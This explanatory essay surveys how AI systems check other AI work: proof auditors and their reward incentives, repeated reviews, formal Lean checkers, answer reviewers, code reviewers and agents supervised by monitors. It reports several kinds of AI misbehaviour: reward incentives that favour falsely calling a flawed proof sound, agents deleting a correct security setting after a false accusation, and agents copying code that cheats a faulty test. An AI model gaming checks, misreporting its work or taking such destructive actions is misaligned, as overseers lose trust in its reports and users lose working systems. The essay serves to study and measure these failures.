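| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
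| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A proof with a fatal flaw earns the writer 0.24 if its self-assessment reports the flaw and nothing if it reports that the proof is sound. Repairing the flaw earns 1, about four times as much as reporting it. If the two weights were reversed, a fatally flawed proof with an accurate self-assessment would earn 0.76, and the writer would have much less incentive to solve the problem.

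These incentives depend on the auditor detecting the flaw. If it misses a fatal error and scores the proof 1, the writer receives a reward of 1.00 for reporting no error and 0.76 for reporting the error, so training favours the false claim.

The formula also encourages a writer to call a proof correct without much confidence in it. Suppose the auditor will score a proof either 0 or 1, and the chance of a 1 is $p$. A writer that calls the proof correct gets an average reward of $p$, while one that reports a fatal flaw gets at most $0.76p + 0.24(1 - p)$. The first reward is higher whenever $p$ is above one half, so a writer that maximised this reward would call a proof correct if it had a 60 per cent chance of passing.

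### Labels without mathematicians

As the proof writer improved, its errors became subtler and mathematicians needed longer to score its proofs. Shao and colleagues first gave the mathematicians several of the auditor's reports on each proof, to point out possible faults. They then automated the scoring:

1. The auditor writes $n$ separate reports on a proof.
2. For each report that finds faults, the meta-verifier makes $m$ separate checks. The report counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
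3. If at least $k$ valid reports give the lowest score that any report gave, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1.
5. In any other case, the proof goes to a mathematician or is left out of the training data.

Suppose $n$ is 8 and $k$ is 2. Five reports find nothing wrong, two score the proof 0, and one scores it 0.5. If the meta-verifier confirms both of the reports that gave 0, the label is 0. If it confirms only one of them, the proof goes to a mathematician or is dropped from the data. If it confirms none of the three critical reports, the label is 1.

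This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no rate of agreement.

The procedure guards against invented faults better than against missed ones. It gives a proof a low score only when several reports of a fault are confirmed, but gives it a label of 1 whenever no fault is found. If all eight reports miss the same error, the proof enters the training data as sound, and the next version of the auditor learns to accept it. If a lender's auditor made a similar mistake, the borrower's default would eventually expose it. Proofs have no equivalent outcome, so the error could persist until a mathematician happened to read the proof.

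### Scores from the auditor and scores from mathematicians

DeepSeek's auditor graded some of the tests of the finished system, and mathematicians graded the others.

| Test | Who scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | The system's auditor | Higher scores than GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | The system's auditor | Scores rose as the writer revised its proofs up to seven times |
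| IMO 2025 | Mathematicians | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Mathematicians | 4 of 6 solved, with part marks on another (73.8 per cent) |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | Mathematicians | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Mathematicians | Ahead of Google DeepMind's gold-medal IMO system on the basic half, and close to it on the advanced half |

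The first comparison is unfair to the other two models because DeepSeek had trained its proof writer to satisfy this particular auditor. The olympiad and Putnam scores are much stronger evidence. The system reached gold-medal level at both olympiads, and it could not optimise against the human graders' judgement during the contest runs. The scores do not show how much the meta-verifier contributed, since Shao and colleagues report no contest results for a version trained without it.

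The contest scores also came from a search that used a lot of compute. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and then 64 reports on each one, or 4,096 reports before any revision. It took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, paired each with eight of its reports, preferring critical ones, and wrote a revised proof from every pair. The search stopped when a proof passed in all 64 of its reports, or after 16 rounds. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed in all its reports. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

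### Why eight readings are worth less than they seem

Accepting a proof only after many readings should help when an error is easy to overlook. If one reading catches a flaw with probability $q$, and the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ readings catches it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is 30 per cent, eight readings catch the flaw 94 per cent of the time. False alarms also accumulate. An auditor that wrongly objects to a sound proof in 2 per cent of readings would reject 15 per cent of sound proofs after eight readings and 73 per cent after 64. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, 64 readings would reject only 6 per cent. Requiring every reading to accept the proof is therefore practical only if false alarms are very rare or keep recurring in the same few proofs.

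Repeated readings by one model are not independent, because they use the same weights and differ only in that the model chooses some of its words at random. If the model cannot recognise a certain kind of error, it will miss that error on every reading. In the extreme case, an auditor might always catch the same three flaws in ten and never catch the other seven, so eight readings would catch 30 per cent of flaws, the same as one reading.

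Most cases fall somewhere in between. When $q$ varies from one flaw to another, the share caught after $n$ readings is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1 - q)^n\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over flaws. For a given average $q$, this share is highest when every flaw is equally easy to catch.

DeepSeek's design probably makes the overlap worse. In each round of training, the proof writer started as a copy of the auditor, and from the second round the auditor started from a model that could both write and audit proofs. In the contest runs, a single model wrote and judged the proofs. An error that the writer fails to detect is therefore likely to get past the auditor too.

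In July 2026, Kong, Wu and colleagues tested an eight-reading rule on university-level proofs in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. Their auditor, a different model, accepted a proof only if it passed all eight readings. The middle row of the table shows the rates this rule would give if the readings were independent, calculated from the auditor's single-reading rates.

| | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Sound proofs accepted (%) |
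|---|---|---|
| One reading | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| Eight independent readings (calculated) | More than 99.9 | 19.3 |
| Eight readings (measured) | 85.0 | 79.4 |

The auditor's eight readings gave results far closer to those of one reading than to those of eight independent readings. It mostly gave the same verdict each time, which kept sound proofs from being rejected but left 15 per cent of the flawed ones undetected. The test used only 94 proofs, so the gain of eight percentage points comes from a few of them.

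### Correct verdicts with faulty explanations

The same benchmark also tests models more widely as auditors. Mathematicians annotated 888 proofs written by AI models, marking every error and separating fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. Eleven models then judged the proofs and explained their verdicts. Another model compared each explanation with the mathematicians' notes, and its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7 per cent of the time.

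| Model | Sound proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Flawed proofs rejected for sound reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score, 65.1 out of 100, which combines success on sound proofs with soundly explained rejections of flawed ones. About a fifth of its correct rejections rested on a wrong or incomplete explanation, as did a quarter of GPT-5.5-xhigh's. The weakness that Shao and colleagues found in their own auditor was therefore common in other companies' models too, and measuring only the verdicts would have missed it.

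The model that compared the explanations with the mathematicians' notes was gpt-oss-120b, the last one in the table. It was among the worst at finding errors by itself, but it nearly always agreed with experts when it had their notes. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no such notes, so there is less reason to assume it is accurate.

Kong, Wu and colleagues also tested whether rewarding the explanation improves the verdict. They trained one version of an auditor on the verdict alone and another on the explanation as well. On the 94 test proofs, the first version rejected 67.3 per cent of the flawed proofs and accepted 65.5 per cent of the sound ones. The second rejected 72.1 per cent of the flawed proofs and accepted 66.1 per cent of the sound ones. This is better evidence for checking an auditor's reasons than DeepSeek's rise from 0.85 to 0.96, because mathematicians had decided which proofs were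 sound. However, the difference is again only a few proofs.

A more ordinary change to the training data helped more. The researchers had chosen difficult proofs for the mathematicians to label, and most were flawed. An auditor trained on them accepted only 56.8 per cent of sound proofs. The researchers then used the mathematicians' corrections to produce about 1,200 repaired proofs and added those as sound examples. This raised the acceptance rate for sound proofs to 81.4 per cent but lowered the rejection rate for flawed ones from 79.8 to 77.0 per cent.

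A model's skill at writing proofs only partly predicts its skill at checking them. Of the 94 failed proofs by GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best writer in the benchmark, only two failed because the argument was incomplete or misused an earlier step, but 25 of the 112 flawed proofs it wrongly accepted had that type of error. It also rejected 95 sound proofs, almost always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

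Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, then had them judge another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy as a judge was 45.6 per cent before training, 46.0 per cent after training to solve and 62.3 per cent after training to judge. Training to solve made the middle-sized model a worse judge, but it helped the largest one almost as much as training to judge did. Models trained to judge also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them, and their working was shorter. These results lend some support to DeepSeek's decision to start its proof writer from the auditor, even though that decision gives the two models similar blind spots.

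### Proof checkers that follow fixed rules

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a model's judgement by using a formal proof checker. The proof writer has to express every step in a programming language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel has no reward to maximise, and a confident tone does not affect its result. A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, so programmers have written several versions in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that two versions are unlikely to share a bug. Using several versions comes much closer to independent checking than having one model read the proof repeatedly.

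In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for a person to check. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. Their paper *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, each excluding a different fault.

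| Check | Fault it excludes |
|---|---|
| Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis | A proof of the wrong claim |
| Dozens of people compiled the code without errors | Missing or broken parts |
| Two tools matched the theorem in the code to Mathlib's statement | A different theorem under the same name |
| Several separate checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof | Invalid steps, or code that interferes with the checker |

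Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. This check matters because a Lean file can declare new axioms, and one of them could assume the result. One independent checker took 28 minutes to accept the whole proof, and another, called con-leche, took just over three minutes.

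Joachim Breitner had written con-leche a few months earlier. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. He had not seen an agent do this without being asked. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, given the standard axioms of set theory. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier also checks a checker, but it has no comparable guarantee. Who should check the last auditor in such a chain remains an open problem outside formal mathematics.

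A formal checker can verify that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement is the one people care about. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every number that is both even and odd is the sum of two primes, because no such numbers exist. The risk of proving the wrong statement was small for the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement takes only two lines of code and requires every zero of a certain function, apart from a known series of exceptions, to have a real part of one half. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had also described a formal statement in Mathlib, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the statement to be proved.

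The match is less certain when the same company supplies both the proof and the formal statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that nobody had yet tested all of that code systematically. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the blog counts about 38 of 290 results whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed it did.

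People can also disagree about a statement after reading it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, with Lean code, that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents this as a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports that the proof is logically flawless but that mathematicians are debating whether it answers the original question. Members of the Lean community have run the proof through checkers they built, and it passed. More checkers would not end the debate, because they would all check whether the proof establishes the same statement.

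## Reviewers that repair some answers and spoil others

A formal proof checker can reject a bad proof, but it cannot turn a good proof into a bad one. A language model that reviews and rewrites another model's answers can do that kind of damage. Whether its review lowers the error rate depends on a simple sum:

$$\text{correct after review} = \text{correct before} + \text{repairs} - \text{spoils}$$

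A repair is a wrong answer that the review corrects, and a spoil is a right answer that it makes wrong.

*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. A model called Haiku-5-5 drafted an answer to each question with a short justification, and got 786 right. Two other models each read the drafts and justifications and gave final answers, which replaced the drafts.

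| Reviewer | Right when working alone | Repairs | Spoils | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The two reviewers looked equally good when they worked alone, and they repaired about the same number of answers. But Haiku-4-5 spoiled nearly twice as many as the other, so its review left the team with 24 fewer right answers than no review. It also got 41 fewer answers right as a reviewer than it had alone. The comparison cannot separate the effect of seeing the draft answers from the effect of reading their justifications.

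Both reviewers corrected answers and left Haiku-5-5 itself unchanged, so the team would have to pay for another review of the next 1,000 questions.

### Why a good first model is harder to review

If the first model is usually right, a reviewer has few answers to repair and many to spoil. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, turns this into a condition for review to help:

$$c > \frac{p}{1-p}\, s$$

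Here $p$ is the share of answers that were right before review, $c$ is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer repairs, and $s$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. Haiku-5-5 was right 78.6 per cent of the time, which makes the fraction about 3.7. GPT-5.4-mini spoiled 8.4 per cent of the right answers, so it needed to repair at least 31 per cent of the wrong ones to break even, and it repaired 43 per cent. Haiku-4-5 spoiled 15.5 per cent, so it needed to repair 57 per cent, but it repaired only 46 per cent.

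The fraction is 3 for a first model that is right 75 per cent of the time and 19 for one that is right 95 per cent. If Haiku-5-5 had answered 950 questions correctly and GPT-5.4-mini's two rates had stayed the same, the review would have repaired about 22 answers and spoiled about 80. The rates might well change with a better first model, but a reviewer that improves the current model's answers could easily make a more accurate successor's answers worse.

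The rates also depend on which model reads the other's work. Reitich had two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solve 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after reading the other's worked solution. Mistral repaired 263 of its answers and spoiled 10, which raised its accuracy from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent. Llama, the stronger model when working alone, repaired 32 and spoiled 114, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent.

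Many published results give only the accuracy before and after a review, not how many answers the review repaired or spoiled. In a 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. Since only nine answers were wrong to begin with, Reitich calculated that the review spoiled between 8 answers, if it repaired none, and 17, if it repaired all nine.

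### Models that review their own answers

Researchers call this kind of review self-correction, and its results still vary widely. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested it on 29 open models without giving them new information. A second attempt lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on a reading comprehension test, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

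Even when review raised accuracy, it spoiled some correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B repaired 381 mathematics answers and spoiled 44, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. Those 44 were nearly a fifth of the answers it had originally got right. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 reading answers but spoiled 159. Zhang tried five wordings of the instruction on the reading test with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. Wordings that pushed harder for a change of answer increased the number of spoiled answers more than the number of repaired ones.

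*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a 2025 benchmark, reports a more favourable result for a stronger model. With one method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 40.8 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5 per cent of its right ones. With another, it repaired 47.1 per cent and spoiled 4.5 per cent. By Reitich's condition, the first method would help if the model was initially right less than about 84 per cent of the time, and the second if it was right less than about 91 per cent. The benchmark measured these rates on its three hardest tasks, where the model had many wrong answers to repair.

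Models may correct themselves poorly partly because they overlook their own mistakes. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites work by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it appeared to come from someone else. Tsui put this "blind spot" at 64.5 per cent on average.

A reviewer from a different model family might therefore do better. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, compared three reviewers on the same 100 answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had written the answers, and 52 were right. Each reviewer accepted or rejected each answer and explained why. Gemini then had one chance to revise each rejected answer.

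| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Repairs | Spoils | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini found more of its own errors than either of the other reviewers, which doesn't fit well with a blind spot for its own errors. Reviewing each solution in a separate call, rather than in the conversation where it wrote the solution, may have helped. But it also rejected 18 of its right answers, a third of the total. It spoiled only three of them because it ignored the other 15 rejections when revising. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, its final score would have been 43.

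The gain from gpt-oss-20b is unlikely to be luck, but with only 100 problems, its lead over self-review could be. All three reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so some sound arguments may have looked incomplete. Using Llama, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, doubled the cost without changing anything.

### When an agent believes an invented fault

Gemini's reluctance to change its answers protected it from its own bad reviews. AI agents that can change files and settings are often less reluctant to change their work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 365 tasks in which the agent's work was already correct, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agent could not check the claim because the necessary facts were in a system it could not reach. The right response was to leave the work alone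 and ask for the missing evidence.

In one task, a senior colleague blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error. The agent found no replacement certificate and recognised that deleting the setting would disable secure connections to the site, but deleted it anyway. Among the 14 models tested, the worst damaged correct work in 60 per cent of its runs. Stronger models often found the evidence supporting their work but still damaged it. A software gate that used live warning signals from the benchmark cut the measured harm by 74 per cent.

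The accusations came from sources such as colleagues and misleading project files, so Mao et al. did not measure how often AI reviewers cause this kind of harm. But a reviewer that invents a fault puts an agent in much the same position. The harm from false alarms therefore depends on both how often the reviewer is wrong and how readily the first model gives in.

### Choosing a reviewer with a few verified answers

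A team that wants to count the answers a reviewer repairs and spoils needs to know the right answers, and verifying them can be expensive. Bui and Mai propose an outcome audit for a team that already has every reviewer's answers and must either keep all the drafts or use one reviewer's answers for the whole batch. The audit verifies only as many answers as it needs to make that choice.

Their example has two reviewers and four questions.

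| Question | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | D | D |

The reviewers gave the same answers to questions 1 and 4, so checking those can't show which reviewer is better. Either reviewer could still win by two on questions 2 and 3. If the team verifies question 2 and the answer is B, reviewer 1 leads by one. Reviewer 2 can then at most tie by winning question 3, so the team can choose reviewer 1 after a single check. If the answer to question 2 is D, both reviewers are wrong and the team has to verify question 3 as well.

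For a larger batch, the audit calculates the largest lead that each rival could still have over the proposed choice:

$$U = \sum_{\text{verified}} d + \sum_{\text{unverified}} d_{\max}$$

On each verified question, $d$ is 1 if only the rival was right, −1 if only the proposed choice was right, and 0 otherwise. On each unverified question, $d_{\max}$ is the largest value $d$ could take. The audit stops when no rival's $U$ exceeds the number of right answers the team is willing to give up. Until then, it verifies the question expected to most reduce the largest possible leads. Choosing a poor question wastes money but cannot make the final guarantee false.

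The full study used 2,000 questions and four models. Each model drafted answers in turn, with the other three as reviewers. Bui and Mai used the audit to choose a procedure based on 700 of the questions, then scored that procedure on 1,000 others. The table compares the chosen procedure with picking the model that scores best alone.

| Model that wrote the drafts | Chosen by solo score (% right) | Chosen by audit (% right) | Best choice in hindsight (% right) |
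|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Haiku-5-5 | 76.2 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.5 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 75.0 | 76.9 | 78.0 |

The audit's choices were 2.94 percentage points more accurate on average (95 per cent interval 1.51 to 4.37). In two of the four cases, the audit's choice was to keep the drafts and use no reviewer. For GPT-5.4-mini's drafts, this made accuracy 4.8 points higher.

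The audit needed to verify about 223 of the 700 answers on average to get within one percentage point of the best procedure, compared with 599 when answers were verified in random order. Most of the saving came from skipping questions on which everyone agreed, since a simple rule that favoured disagreements needed only 239. Verifying all 700 answers led to choices that were 80.0 per cent accurate, compared with 79.7 per cent for the audit. The audit therefore saves money by verifying fewer answers, while the gain in accuracy comes from judging reviewers by the answers they give after reading the drafts.

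When Bui and Mai allowed the team to use a model's independent answers in place of a review, the choices averaged 80.3 per cent. On these questions, asking one of the better models without a review would have worked at least as well.

A second experiment found no gain from the audit. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, read tables of forecasts and actual values and chose one of four figures as the requested statistic. The same model then reviewed its answers under three different instructions. Before the review, 154 of 512 test answers were right, compared with about 128 expected from guessing. One instruction repaired 79 answers and spoiled 65, while another repaired 49 and spoiled 35, so both ended with 168 right. The third reached 175. Choosing an instruction by the audit or by the solo scores gave the same result, 168 right answers. The uncertainty allows a difference of more than four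 points either way, but there was little to gain from the choice because most answers were wrong under all three instructions.

This kind of audit compares procedures but does not establish that any of them is good enough. Bui and Mai also examined 48 AI-written reports on electricity demand in Singapore, with two rules for deciding which figure to publish. The rules disagreed on only five reports. Recalculating those five showed that both rules were wrong every time, which proved that they tied exactly across all 48. When Bui and Mai recalculated the rest, they found that each rule was right on just eight reports. On the other 35, the rules agreed on a wrong figure, but comparing the rules did not require checking reports where they agreed.

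### CriticGPT and the training of ChatGPT

People's ratings of ChatGPT's answers help to train it, but raters miss errors, especially in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to point out faults to the raters. Better ratings could then improve ChatGPT itself, not just the answer under review.

To train CriticGPT, researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. They also asked the contractors to confirm that an existing AI reviewer missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these judgements, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Versions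 trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because people agreed less about which critique was better when there was no known bug to look for.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

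CriticGPT also invented faults and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did. The researchers could adjust this by generating many critiques and choosing among them with a bonus for each extra comment. A larger bonus led to critiques that caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques found more problems than people working alone and reported fewer false ones than CriticGPT alone.

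McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. In 24 per cent of the cases where it reported a problem, a second person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without CriticGPT, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24 per cent covers only the answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, the result shows that CriticGPT could direct people to answers that deserved another look, even though most of those answers were not code.

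The researchers tested whether CriticGPT helped find faults, but not whether using it in training reduced ChatGPT's errors. Training ChatGPT with and without CriticGPT's help would have been expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledged that this assumption could be wrong if CriticGPT introduced consistent biases of its own.

### What AI code reviewers catch now

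OpenAI's later code reviewer can read a whole project and run its code, which CriticGPT could not do. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

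Each $C$ is a cost, measured here in minutes. Suppose a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50 per cent chance of being correct saves 20 minutes on average, while one with a 20 per cent chance loses a minute. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a check used as a training reward should put catching as many errors as possible ahead of avoiding false alarms.

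Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46 per cent for code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 53 per cent for code written by people. These figures are a poor measure of how many faults were repaired. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying an edit or closing a discussion does not show that the fault is gone. A change that spoiled correct code to fix a fault the reviewer had invented would also count as a success.

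In a November 2026 experiment, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches, or small code changes, written by AI agents. All the patches had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were already known to be wrong by a stricter standard. Each reviewer worked at three levels of effort. The reviewers could run code and accept or reject a patch, but they could not rewrite it.

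| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Right patches rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 | 2 |
| Opus, medium | 26 | 2 |
| Opus, high | 25 | 2 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 | 3 |
| Haiku, low | 43 | 2 |
| Haiku, high | 28 | 4 |

Even the best setting let through 45 per cent of the wrong patches. Suppose 167 of 1,000 new patches are wrong, about the rate in the benchmark's records. Opus at high effort would reject about 91 of the wrong patches and 48 of the right ones. The share of correct patches among those accepted would rise from 83.3 to 91.2 per cent, but somebody would still have to write replacements for the rejected ones.

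The reviewers may have been right to accept some of the 55 patches counted as wrong. In a later check, Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three reviewers, judged that for 32 of these patches the original request did not require the behaviour that the stricter test checked for. Without those 32, only 23 wrong patches remain, too few to show clearly that more effort helps.

False alarms were rare in this experiment, but *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models often rejected correct programs. Asking the models to explain their verdicts and propose corrections made their judgements worse. The five models in that study were mostly older and could only read the code, whereas the Claude models could also run it to check for suspected defects. The Claude models also had instructions to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant defect. These differences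 probably explain much of the disagreement between the results, though no experiment has tested their effects separately.

### Rejected cheats that spread anyway

A reviewer can judge almost every case correctly and still fail to stop an error from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave teams of AI agents programming problems in which one faulty test rejected every correct program. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating meant writing such code to pass the faulty test. Agents could read a record of their teammates' code.

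In one of the 17 experiments, an AI reviewer labelled each submission in the record as accepted or rejected. It accepted only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In a separate experiment, only 4 of 68 agents cheated when the record was empty and their instructions did not explain how the system accepted work.

Agents did copy a rejected cheat less often than an approved one. In another experiment, 96 per cent of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted. This fell to 68 per cent with an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. But the record still contained working code for passing a test that no honest program could pass, so the next agent could still copy it.

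Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When the record showed one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record labelled a cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission had a label, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

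Most of the experiments, including the one with the AI reviewer, used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the 34 per cent is a result for one model on one kind of problem. Some other models were also easily influenced, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid kept every model's weights fixed, so the agents' behaviour changed only because of what they had read. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty. The rate was 32 per cent among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent, so starting a new conversation removed most of the difference. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might prevent much of the copying, but nobody has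 tested this. It is also unknown whether cheats that enter a model's training data would have a lasting effect, which a new conversation could not undo.

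## AI researchers that retrain other models against measured failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents retrain other models, whereas Vaid's agents influenced one another only through what they read. The study first appeared in August 2026 under a stronger title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each team of agents received a smaller model with a known fault, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, and had to find a way to train it out. Researchers call such faults alignment failures because the model does not behave as its developers intend.

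The agents and the program that scores their work together form the auditor. Its outcome data are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions marked by a fixed method. The update channel is much wider than in automated reward design, where a language model could rewrite only a robot's reward. These agents choose the training data and method, and can change any of the primary model's weights.

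### One cycle of the search

Before the search starts, four other agents survey published training methods. Each research agent then receives a briefing that describes the failure, names three to five benchmarks with the primary model's current score on each, and lists the rules. It contains no test questions. Five agents work on the same failure in parallel, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop improving:

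1. The agent reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web, and ranks a few possible methods.
2. It writes up its first choice as a short paper without results. The system locks the text, so the agent cannot later change its explanation to suit the scores.
3. Two monitors read the code. One rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or training text written by the agent itself or a larger model. The other checks that the code matches the paper.
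4. The code trains the primary model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator loads the new weights, runs the benchmarks and returns only the scores.
6. The scores and code go to a forum that all five agents can read. The agent then begins a new session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

The evaluator also runs a hidden test, another benchmark for the same failure. Its questions are stored under a separate user account that the agents cannot access, so they stay secret even if the agents disobey instructions.

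For deception, the primary model was Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. It answered plain questions correctly but contradicted itself under pressure, such as when a user offered a $200 tip for a more welcome answer. The winning method recorded the model's answers to plain questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. It also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement, such as one naming a country's capital, was true or false. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. Without the true statements, the model might have learned to contradict everything.

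### The share of the gap closed

The evaluator measures progress on each benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

where the baseline is the primary model's score before the agents trained it and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap, and so does raising one from 0.90 to 0.95. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the result is −0.25.

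The agents try to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. For $n$ benchmarks, this is

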